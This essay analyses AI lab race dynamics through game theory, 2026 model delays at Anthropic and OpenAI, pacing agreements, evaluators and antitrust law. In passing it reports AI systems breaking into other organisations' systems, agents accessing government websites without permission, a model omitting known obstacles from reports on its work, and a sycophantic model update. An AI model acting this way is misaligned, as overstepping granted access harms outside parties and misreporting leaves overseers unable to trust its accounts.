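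Decisions at AI labs involve managers, staff and investors, so evidence on how groups behave is also relevant. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some, from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Teams, usually of two or three people, played governments and technology companies, and at least 39 sessions included someone with expert knowledge of AI or its governance. The teams playing companies generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and cooperation usually happened only when governments stepped in.

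This resembles what the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game, and had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game's designers had also set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

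## What AI companies have shipped, delayed and withheld

Outsiders can see some of what AI labs release and withhold, but they can't see what a lab gains or loses by shipping, whereas participants in an experiment know their payoffs. The public record became much more useful in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models and paused training, sometimes while the other carried on.

### What the record could show

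We can infer little about a lab's incentives from a release unless we also know what its rivals were doing. The table shows a lab's best choice under three assumptions about its payoffs.

| Assumption | When rivals hold back | When rivals ship |
|---|---|---|
| **Shipping is dominant** | Ship | Ship |
| **The labs are in an assurance game** | Hold back | Ship |
| **Each lab pays for part of the damage it does** | Ship a limited version | Ship a limited version |

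The last row describes the lab from the earlier example that has to compensate outsiders, so it stops at half its maximum capability whatever the other four labs do.

When every lab ships, we can't tell which of the first two assumptions is true, so we learn more when labs behave differently. Neither assumption fits a lab that limits its best model while its rivals ship theirs in full. If a lab ships without limits while its rivals wait, only the assumption that shipping is the dominant strategy fits.

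### Shorter tests and conditional promises

Several signs in spring 2025 suggested that OpenAI was releasing models with less testing. The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and the Financial Times described a cut from months to days. After a quick update to GPT-4o, an OpenAI employee wrote on X that "the public is getting our best faster than ever." The update made the model agree with almost anything users told it, and OpenAI withdrew it a few days later.

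Competition could explain the shorter tests, but so could better testing tools. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, that it could now deploy better models more often and needed tests that kept pace, with deeper checks from time to time.

Under another clause in the framework, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In a shorter version on its website, OpenAI wrote "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

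The reasoning behind the clause resembles the two-lab example in which the first release does all the damage. Once criminals can get help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help them. The clause turns the weak claim into company policy. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far OpenAI can relax its safeguards, but one careless lab could still lower the standard for the others, much as the most reckless player sets the common level in Polborn's model.

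Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, the company had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In the new policy, as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

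The rule requires a lab to delay if it has a significant lead, whether or not its rivals hold back. This makes sense if the danger comes from the most capable system in the world, because only a delay by the leader would then reduce the danger. But if all five labs in the running example adopted the rule and were about equally capable, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to delay, even if all of them would prefer a joint delay.

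Anthropic's rule also reverses a result from Fudenberg and Koh, in which a profit-seeking leader becomes less willing to wait as its lead grows. The rule would suit a company that wants to use its lead to reduce the danger and worries that it couldn't do so if it were behind.

### Claude Mythos and the models that followed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but released it only to selected partners. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that this was partly because the company said the model was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. The decision made the title of Transformer's then-recent piece on Anthropic's rewrite, *The end of voluntary pauses*, look premature.

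On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. The public had waited between six and ten weeks, much less than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated for a lab without rivals. Competition may have shortened the wait, but the blocks also made a long wait less necessary.

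The Next Web also reports that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader in publicly available AI. This suggests that no rival had released anything as capable in the meantime, so Anthropic could probably have taken the lead in April. It gave up some weeks of that lead when it could do so without falling behind, which is consistent with its February policy.

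Critics of the limits on Fable 5 also objected that Anthropic had quietly downgraded some requests, and within two days of the release the company was changing course. The model went offline on June 12. It was still offline a week later because the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to close off a way to bypass its safeguards first, so this period offline is not evidence of what Anthropic would have chosen.

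In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release "Model 2", which it described as noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to sell, so withholding Model 2 may not have been a sacrifice for safety. It also kept using the model "heavily" for coding and other work.

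### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a Critical model is roughly one that can break into many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

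Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many Astra and cybersecurity projects that did not yet meet a tougher security standard. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the company said it was not simply reacting to the break-in.

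At around the same time, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, but Axios wrote that "neither is stopping".

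OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but in late September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". GPT-6.1 had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without permission.

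OpenAI never released GPT-6.1. It shipped GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after announcing the delay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then it had resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet. Anthropic kept updating its Mythos and Fable models that autumn.

It isn't clear that the extra weeks produced a better-behaved model than GPT-6, which was already on sale. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model communicated with users about its work. The quoted comparison doesn't include GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on that model.

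OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity but released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Its Preparedness Framework required a halt at the Critical level only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had written in 2025 that it would update the framework before reaching that level. Axios reported in August that a rewrite was under way. Competition might still have led OpenAI to treat a rule for stopping as permission to release models with more protection.

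### Anthropic's delay in November

In an essay on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which dates the delay from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

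According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called the delays costly, but the passages of his essay quoted in news reports give no figure for the cost. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

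Faster development makes those weeks more valuable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which tests frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks bring as much progress as 12 weeks did a year ago. But even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring almost 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

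Anthropic's decision to wait in November was probably more cautious than its February policy required. OpenAI had just shipped a new model, and if labs are only a few months apart, Anthropic had at most a small lead. The policy might still have required the wait if Anthropic regards a few months as a "significant lead".

### Which prediction fits best

Anthropic and OpenAI have not consistently released each new best model immediately, as they would if shipping were the dominant strategy. Anthropic delayed Mythos and had no plans to release Model 2, and OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios investigation based on more than two dozen people with knowledge of the companies' discussions. They described unreleased models at both companies that surpass every public model in mathematics, science and AI research, and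 staff said that some may never be released. The time needed to prepare a product can't explain a decision never to release it.

Still, each lab shipped while the other was holding something back. Anthropic updated its models in the autumn when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, and OpenAI shipped GPT-6.2 during Anthropic's pretraining delay. OpenAI advertised that its new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If the companies were in an assurance game and could see each other waiting, both should have waited.

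These episodes are a weak test of the assurance game, because the companies held back different things. A lab that postpones training its next model still sells its current models, so its rival still faces competition. Labs also can't respond to restraint they don't know about. Anthropic disclosed its summer training pause only at the end of August, and news of its pretraining delay came out after OpenAI had shipped GPT-6.2.

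The two companies may not have been reacting to each other when they paused in August, because each had just discovered that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Their pauses therefore may not be an example of an assurance game, even though both slowed down at once.

Private costs explain most of the cases better. Anthropic shipped Fable 5 and OpenAI shipped GPT-6.2 with safeguards that limit their use, and both companies paused training after incidents that harmed identifiable outsiders, whom a company may have to compensate. The delays lasted weeks and had no obvious connection to a rival's restraint. However, almost any mixture of shipping and caution fits this explanation, so the cases are only weak evidence for it. A stronger test would be whether labs become more careful when courts or laws make them pay for more of the damage.

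The written policies fit the weak claim better than the companies' behaviour does. Both policies allow a lab to be less cautious because of what its rivals do, yet in November Anthropic delayed pretraining even though its closest competitor was moving ahead. It may have done so because its view of the danger changed after February. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer. In several of the formal models, a lab races when the danger is below some threshold and becomes willing to wait when the danger is above it.

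The size of the restraint also matters. In *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Kim writes that no one wants to be the first to ease up. Anthropic and OpenAI did ease up without waiting for an agreement, but only for weeks at a time and in parts of their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A lab may be able to delay alone for six weeks but not for a year, so its choice could depend on its rivals only for long delays.

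### Other reasons to wait

A company that cites safety as its reason for delaying or withholding a model may also have had other reasons, some of which would lead to the same decision even if it cared only about profit.

The simplest explanation for the delay is that the product wasn't ready. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 didn't reliably stay within the task and the permissions a user had given it. A business customer would object to that fault whether or not it could lead to a catastrophe. In that case, safety and profit both favored a delay, so we can't infer from it what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

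Reputation may matter more after a year of bad news. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. Some of the resulting distrust falls on the whole industry, like the shared harm in the five-lab example, but a lab that visibly slows down may still stand out, including to recruits. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it.

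Customers can also reward caution, as many individual users seem to have done in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the following days, Axios reported.

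Investors didn't punish the delay in November either. Anthropic had been listed for 11 days when Amodei published his essay, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have moved the price, but a fall would have fit better with the idea that markets force labs to hurry. If caution attracts enough staff, customers and capital, the payoffs of the original dilemma no longer apply.

Legal exposure is part of the private cost in the table, and it grew during this period. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices met new requirements in California and the European Union, and said that some of its internal practices went beyond the law. Outsiders would find it hard to tell fear of regulators from voluntary caution, since a lab can comply with a safety law by taking precautions it says it wanted to take anyway.

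Saving computing power is another possible motive for restricting Mythos. The model was large and expensive to run, which may have made a wide release unattractive in April. A restricted release also leaves more chips free for research, as Gan's point about shared computing implies.

A company can still use a withheld model to help with research. The clearest case is Model 2, which Anthropic kept using while stating that it was not slowing development broadly. The company may still have been racing in development even though it held back the release. Anthropic has told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate the risk.

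Anthropic has since taken a small step to limit this advantage. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz describes the waiting period as experimental. The delay is short compared with the months that separate the leading labs, but it applies to internal research, a part of the race that customers never see.

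### The limits of a self-reported record

Most of these facts come from the companies, which have good reason to publicise a delay and little reason to publicise a release that went ahead over staff objections. The public learned of the shorter tests of 2025 from the press. Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Kim, he left Anthropic before his stock options vested and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a more mixed account, in which Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced into its decision.

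The length of a delay is also uncertain, because outsiders never saw the original plan. Amodei counts his six weeks from November, but only Anthropic knows whether the chips, data and staff would have been ready then. OpenAI's seven weeks run from an announcement to the release of a different model, and GPT-6.1 might have needed more work in any case.

The detailed cases come from two companies within eight months, and several followed the same wave of incidents, so they can't be treated as independent observations. They also provide little evidence about labs in China or American labs that disclose less. A lab that has never announced a delay may have shipped everything as soon as it was ready, or may have held some releases back without saying so.

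A proper test of the strong claim would require a lab to know that all its close rivals had stopped, and no lab was in that position in 2026. Even when Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in August, they kept selling their existing models and developing new ones.

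## Why agreements to hold back are hard, and what could change the best response

When Anthropic and OpenAI held back, they mostly acted alone and for weeks at a time. An agreement could achieve more. In the five-lab example, every lab's payoff rises from −2 to 0 if all five hold back. But even if all five want an agreement, it can fail because they can't settle who takes part, what counts as holding back, who bears the burden or how to catch a lab that cheats.

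### Who has to join

Suppose an agreement binds every lab that signs it, so each lab only has to decide whether to sign. The table shows the payoffs when some labs hold back and the rest ship.

| Labs that hold back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff of each lab that holds back** | – | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Payoff of each lab that ships** | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |

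If three of the five labs hold back, they get −2 each, the same as if everyone shipped, so their agreement helps only the two labs outside it. If four hold back, they gain, because each gets −1. But the fifth lab then gets 2, the highest payoff in the table, so each lab would like the other four to sign without it.

A clause that voids the agreement unless all five labs sign removes this temptation. If the other four sign, a lab gets 0 by signing and −2 by refusing, because its refusal frees the others to ship. A lab that expects another to refuse also loses nothing by signing, because the agreement will be void either way.

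A clause that requires all five signatures is weak because, if one lab refuses, the other four do better by signing a new agreement among themselves (−1 each) than by all going back to shipping (−2 each). A lab that foresees this can refuse, wait for the smaller agreement and get 2. A clause that requires only four signatures is more believable, because three labs gain nothing by continuing without a fourth. But it still lets one lab stay out, and every lab would rather be the one outside than sign.

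David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, thinks very few companies need to take part. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "You guys are the frontier", and said they could slow down without anyone's permission. If he is right that the two companies have a duopoly, the two-lab table applies. Having only one rival makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but shipping is still each lab's dominant strategy in that table.

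Sacks's better argument is that a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to massive product liability, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. If those costs are large enough, each company gains by holding back even if the others don't, so there is no dilemma to solve.

### What counts as holding back

The labs also have to define what they are agreeing to. In the version of the example where each lab chooses a capability between 0 and 1, suppose all five accept a limit of 0.5. Each then gets 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, which is better than the −2 each gets when all five choose 1. But if nobody can measure capability to within 0.1, a lab can release a system at 0.6 and describe it as 0.5, which earns it an extra 0.2. If all five do this, each gets −1.2.

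In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how the *perplexity* of its models had improved over the years and called on other labs to do the same, according to *AI #196*, a post by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model.

Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that changes gradually. But OpenAI's figures describe models after pretraining, and much of a system's ability comes from later training and tools. Labs would also have to test their models on the same text and in the same way. Under a pacing agreement, a lab would want its figure to look poor, so it might report the figure for a model weaker than its best.

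A limit on time may be easier to check than a limit on capability. In September, Amodei described pacing as taking "adequate time to align and safeguard" models, without saying how much time is adequate. His November proposals for legislation include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted for itself. To check compliance, an inspector needs only the date training ended and a record of how the company has used the model since. The company could still sell the model at once, because the rule would restrict only its internal research.

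### Who bears the cost

In the earlier example where one lab gains 6 by shipping and the others gain 3, the large lab gets 1 if all five ship and 0 if all five hold back, so it would reject an agreement that the other four want. The smaller labs could pay it to join. If each pays 0.5, the large lab ends at 2 and the others at −0.5, and all five do better than if they all shipped. The difficulty is that the smaller labs would be paying their strongest competitor to keep a product off the market.

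The design of a pause also determines which developers it disadvantages. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety standards. A lab with weaker models can continue until it reaches the same level, so the leader loses part of its lead. If every lab instead stopped for the same period, the leader would keep its lead and the others would lose this chance to catch up.

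Anthropic prefers to protect the lead. In an essay that Felstead quotes, it warned that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could make everyone less safe. This may well be true, but a leading company that cared only about its position would make the same argument, so a company that is behind has little reason to accept it from a competitor.

### Checking compliance

Suppose all five labs sign and a lab caught shipping pays a fine. Shipping still earns it 2, so the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 2 to deter shipping. A fine of 4 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of all breaches, and a fine of 20 is enough if they catch more than one in ten. Large fines can make up for weak inspection, but they are harder to collect and do more harm when an accusation is mistaken.

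Embedded evaluators are meant to improve detection. Amodei proposes that outside experts work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They could observe training runs in progress, which would shorten the time a lab can race unobserved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, another evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture.

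An evaluator may learn things that it cannot pass on. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on METR's study of how fast the company is developing its models. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers, but removed a lot from the published report. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic's rivals would therefore have to take METR's word that the company was keeping an agreement to hold back.

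That makes it important for the evaluators to be independent, and critics doubt that they are. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but a large contract can create a similar conflict of interest. METR, by contrast, says it takes no money from AI companies.

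On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible partners but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged. In a later post, he attributes the shortfall at both companies partly to trade secrets, since even a lab that has done nothing wrong has intellectual property to protect.

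### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement to hold back can benefit its members even if other labs ship. A sixth lab with the same payoffs would ship even if the other five held back. Each of the five would then get −1, compared with −3 if all six shipped. They are 2 better off because, by holding back together, each gives up a gain of 3 and avoids a harm of 5. This difference is the same for any number of outsiders.

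An agreement to hold back becomes pointless if it attracts outsiders, for example because the members leave customers unserved. Two newcomers who would otherwise have stayed out reduce each member's payoff to −2, which cancels the whole gain. A single outsider can also make the agreement fail if the danger depends only on the most powerful system in use, as in Polborn's model. To do so, the outsider has to match the members' best unreleased systems, which takes longer than entering the market.

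Developers who publish their models' weights pose a special problem because they can't withdraw a model once other people have copies. Neither a later agreement nor a fine can undo the release. An agreement that leaves these developers out may achieve little, but including them restricts what *The American Conservative* describes as perhaps the greatest long-term challenge to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

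Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. World Journal's opinion piece *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信* reports that China has officially dismissed calls for a slowdown as a delaying tactic by American companies. It also notes that President Xi Jinping warned in July about losing control of AI and called for international rules, so China may share the concern but distrust the proposal. In his November essay, Amodei supports both talks with China and continued export controls, which would slow China down if it refused to join.

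### Promises that depend on other promises

A promise to hold back is less risky for a lab if it applies only when rivals hold back too. Nigel Howard studied such conditional policies in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) using *metagames*, his formal games in which players choose policies instead of actions.

In the two-lab table, each lab gets 0 if both hold back and −1 if both ship, while a lab that ships alone gets 1 and leaves its rival with −2. Suppose A either ships or holds back, but B chooses a policy. B can always hold back, always ship, match A's action or do the opposite. If B matches, A does best to hold back. But if A holds back, B can get 1 instead of 0 by switching from matching to always shipping. The only equilibrium is still for both labs to ship.

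Howard then added another level, at which A chooses a policy for responding to B's policy. Suppose A holds back if B's policy is to match, and ships otherwise.

| B's policy | A's action | B's action | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always hold back** | Ship | Hold back | −2 |
| **Always ship** | Ship | Ship | −1 |
| **Match A** | Hold back | Hold back | 0 |
| **Do the opposite of A** | Ship | Hold back | −2 |

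B's best policy is now to match. A can't do better either, because against a rival that matches, it gets 0 if it holds back and −1 if it ships. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium of the metagame, even though shipping is dominant in the original game. Both labs shipping under every circumstance is also an equilibrium.

The objection is that Howard replaced the prisoner's dilemma with another game, in which A sees B's policy before acting and B can't change that policy afterwards. If B could change it, B could announce that it will match A's choice, wait until A has held back and then ship. Two labs that decide in secret and can break their promises still face the prisoner's dilemma.

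Anthropic made a public promise of this kind in the essay Felstead quotes, where it said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its rivals can see this policy, but it doesn't bind the company. Conditional promises also don't guarantee that anyone will hold back. If each of the five labs promised to hold back once the other four had done so, all of them could keep shipping forever without breaking a promise.

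In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz showed how policies could be both visible and binding. Each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code. If both labs submit a program that holds back when the other program is an exact copy of itself and ships otherwise, each lab gets 0. If one lab submits anything else, the other's program ships, so the lab that deviated gets −1 at best. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium even though the programs play only once.

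The test is so strict that two labs with slightly different cooperative programs would both ship. It also requires a computer that runs the programs as submitted. An agreement that takes effect only when all five labs sign the same text works in a similar way, but a court or regulator has to enforce it instead of a computer.

### Changing the payoffs

A government can also make holding back the better choice by charging labs for each release, even if the labs don't trust one another. Shipping adds 2 to a lab's payoff, so any charge above 2 makes holding back the dominant strategy. All five labs then hold back, pay nothing, and get a payoff of 0.

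A charge of 4 would equal the harm that each release does to the other four labs. The size of the charge matters if one lab gains 6 by shipping. Its release lowers the five labs' payoffs by 5 in total, so their combined payoff still rises by 1. With a charge of 4, that lab gains 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 by shipping, while the labs that gain only 3 hold back. A charge above 5 would stop its release too, even though the release benefits the labs overall. The charge should also cover harm to the public, but regulators would have to estimate that harm before the release.

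Other rules change the gain b or the harm h in different ways.

| Rule | Gain to the shipper | Harm to each lab per release | What the labs do | Each lab's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 3 | 1 | All ship | −2 |
| **Charge of 2.5** | 0.5 | 1 | All hold back | 0 |
| **Licensing, with every licence refused** | 0 | 1 | All hold back | 0 |
| **Mandatory tests that remove 80% of the harm** | 2 | 0.2 | All ship | 1 |
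| **Mandatory tests that remove none of it** | 2 | 1 | All ship | −3 |

Liability makes a lab pay only if something goes wrong. If a release has a 1% chance of causing damage of 300, the expected cost is 3 and the lab holds back. But if the lab has only 100 to lose, the expected cost is 1, so it ships. Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harm than to a rare catastrophe. In the passages thezvi quotes from his essay, Amodei supports keeping existing liability law but rejects the view that it is enough on its own.

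Licensing takes away the gain from releasing a model that the regulator has refused to approve. It can stop a release before any harm occurs, but it depends on the regulator's judgement, and companies that receive licences may profit from having fewer competitors.

Mandatory tests let the labs ship but are meant to make shipping less harmful. In the table, testing directly lowers each lab's payoff by 1, for example through delay. No lab would test on its own, because its payoff from shipping would fall from 2 to 1.8. When the law makes all five labs test, each gets 1, which is better than universal restraint. The bottom row shows how much this depends on the quality of the tests, since a useless test lowers payoffs without reducing the danger.

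An opinion article in the Financial Express similarly argues that if every frontier developer has to meet the same requirements, a company can delay a risky system without giving its rivals an advantage. It also warns that expensive requirements could keep smaller competitors out, and suggests lighter ones for less capable systems.

Amodei would combine testing with a form of licensing. In June he proposed giving the government the legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Sacks has called Amodei's approach a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in the United States. Fortune (2026), covering the dispute, pointed out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

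### The joint proposals and accords of 2026

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* dealt mainly with measurement and checking, and it committed no lab to anything. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

Amodei's September essay addressed more of the problems. It proposed that embedded evaluators check compliance, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, but a company gives up little by endorsing an idea in public. *World Journal* reports that Meta and the chip maker Nvidia objected.

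Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Safety work is easier to agree on than a limit on what each company may build or sell.

The White House accord of September 29 included more companies but committed them to less. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, internal teams that check the monitoring, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. These measures deal with compliance inside each company and don't limit how fast it develops its models or when it releases them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

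Contacts between the United States and China on AI have dealt with accidents. After Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *World Journal* recommends such a hotline as a minimum step for countries that don't yet trust each other enough to limit development. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't give either side a reason to slow down.

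Legislation could deal with participation, definitions and enforcement together, because a law applies to every company within its reach. Amodei's November 30 proposals include mandatory risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without corresponding safeguards.

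Critics of these proposals want stricter rules. Representative Greg Casar said that Congress should ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. The blogger thezvi supports many of Amodei's ideas but doubts that risk assessments and tests will constrain companies. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and another that it actually uses. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation, so neither version looks close to becoming law. The administration's Super Intelligence task force, which first met in late October, is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

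### Is a pacing agreement a cartel?

A price-fixing cartel solves a social dilemma for its members. Each seller gains by undercutting the others, but all of them earn less when everyone does it. Antitrust law keeps sellers in this dilemma because their customers benefit from it. The payoffs in the five-lab example fit both a cartel and a safety agreement, because the harm of 1 from a rival's release could be the danger of an accident or the loss of customers to a better product. The labs would welcome an agreement in either case, but the public would have reason to welcome it only if the danger were real.

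Critics from across the political spectrum suspect the companies' motives. Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

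These critics are right that regulation and restraint can protect incumbents. A company with a large lead loses less from a joint slowdown than a newcomer that has yet to sell anything, and it can more easily afford auditors and lawyers. But a company can profit from a rule that also prevents real harm, so it is more useful to examine how an agreement works than why a company supports it. An agreement would be a poor tool for limiting competition if it applied only to models that fail a safety test, was open to newcomers and ended once the fault was fixed.

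*World Journal* reports that share prices fell sharply after the September calls for a slowdown, whereas investors would normally welcome a profitable cartel. This is weak evidence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet listed its shares, so the fall may only show that investors expected the companies to buy fewer chips.

The features that make an agreement effective also make it look like a conspiracy under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually apply the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering their justification. A promise by competing labs not to develop or release products could fall into this category.

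The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If each lab decides for itself to pause under public pressure, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement, but no lab can be sure the others will follow. A formal agreement with notifications, inspections and penalties is more reliable but carries much more legal risk. Felstead considers an intermediate version more defensible. Each lab would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, although one lab's failed test could still stop another's work.

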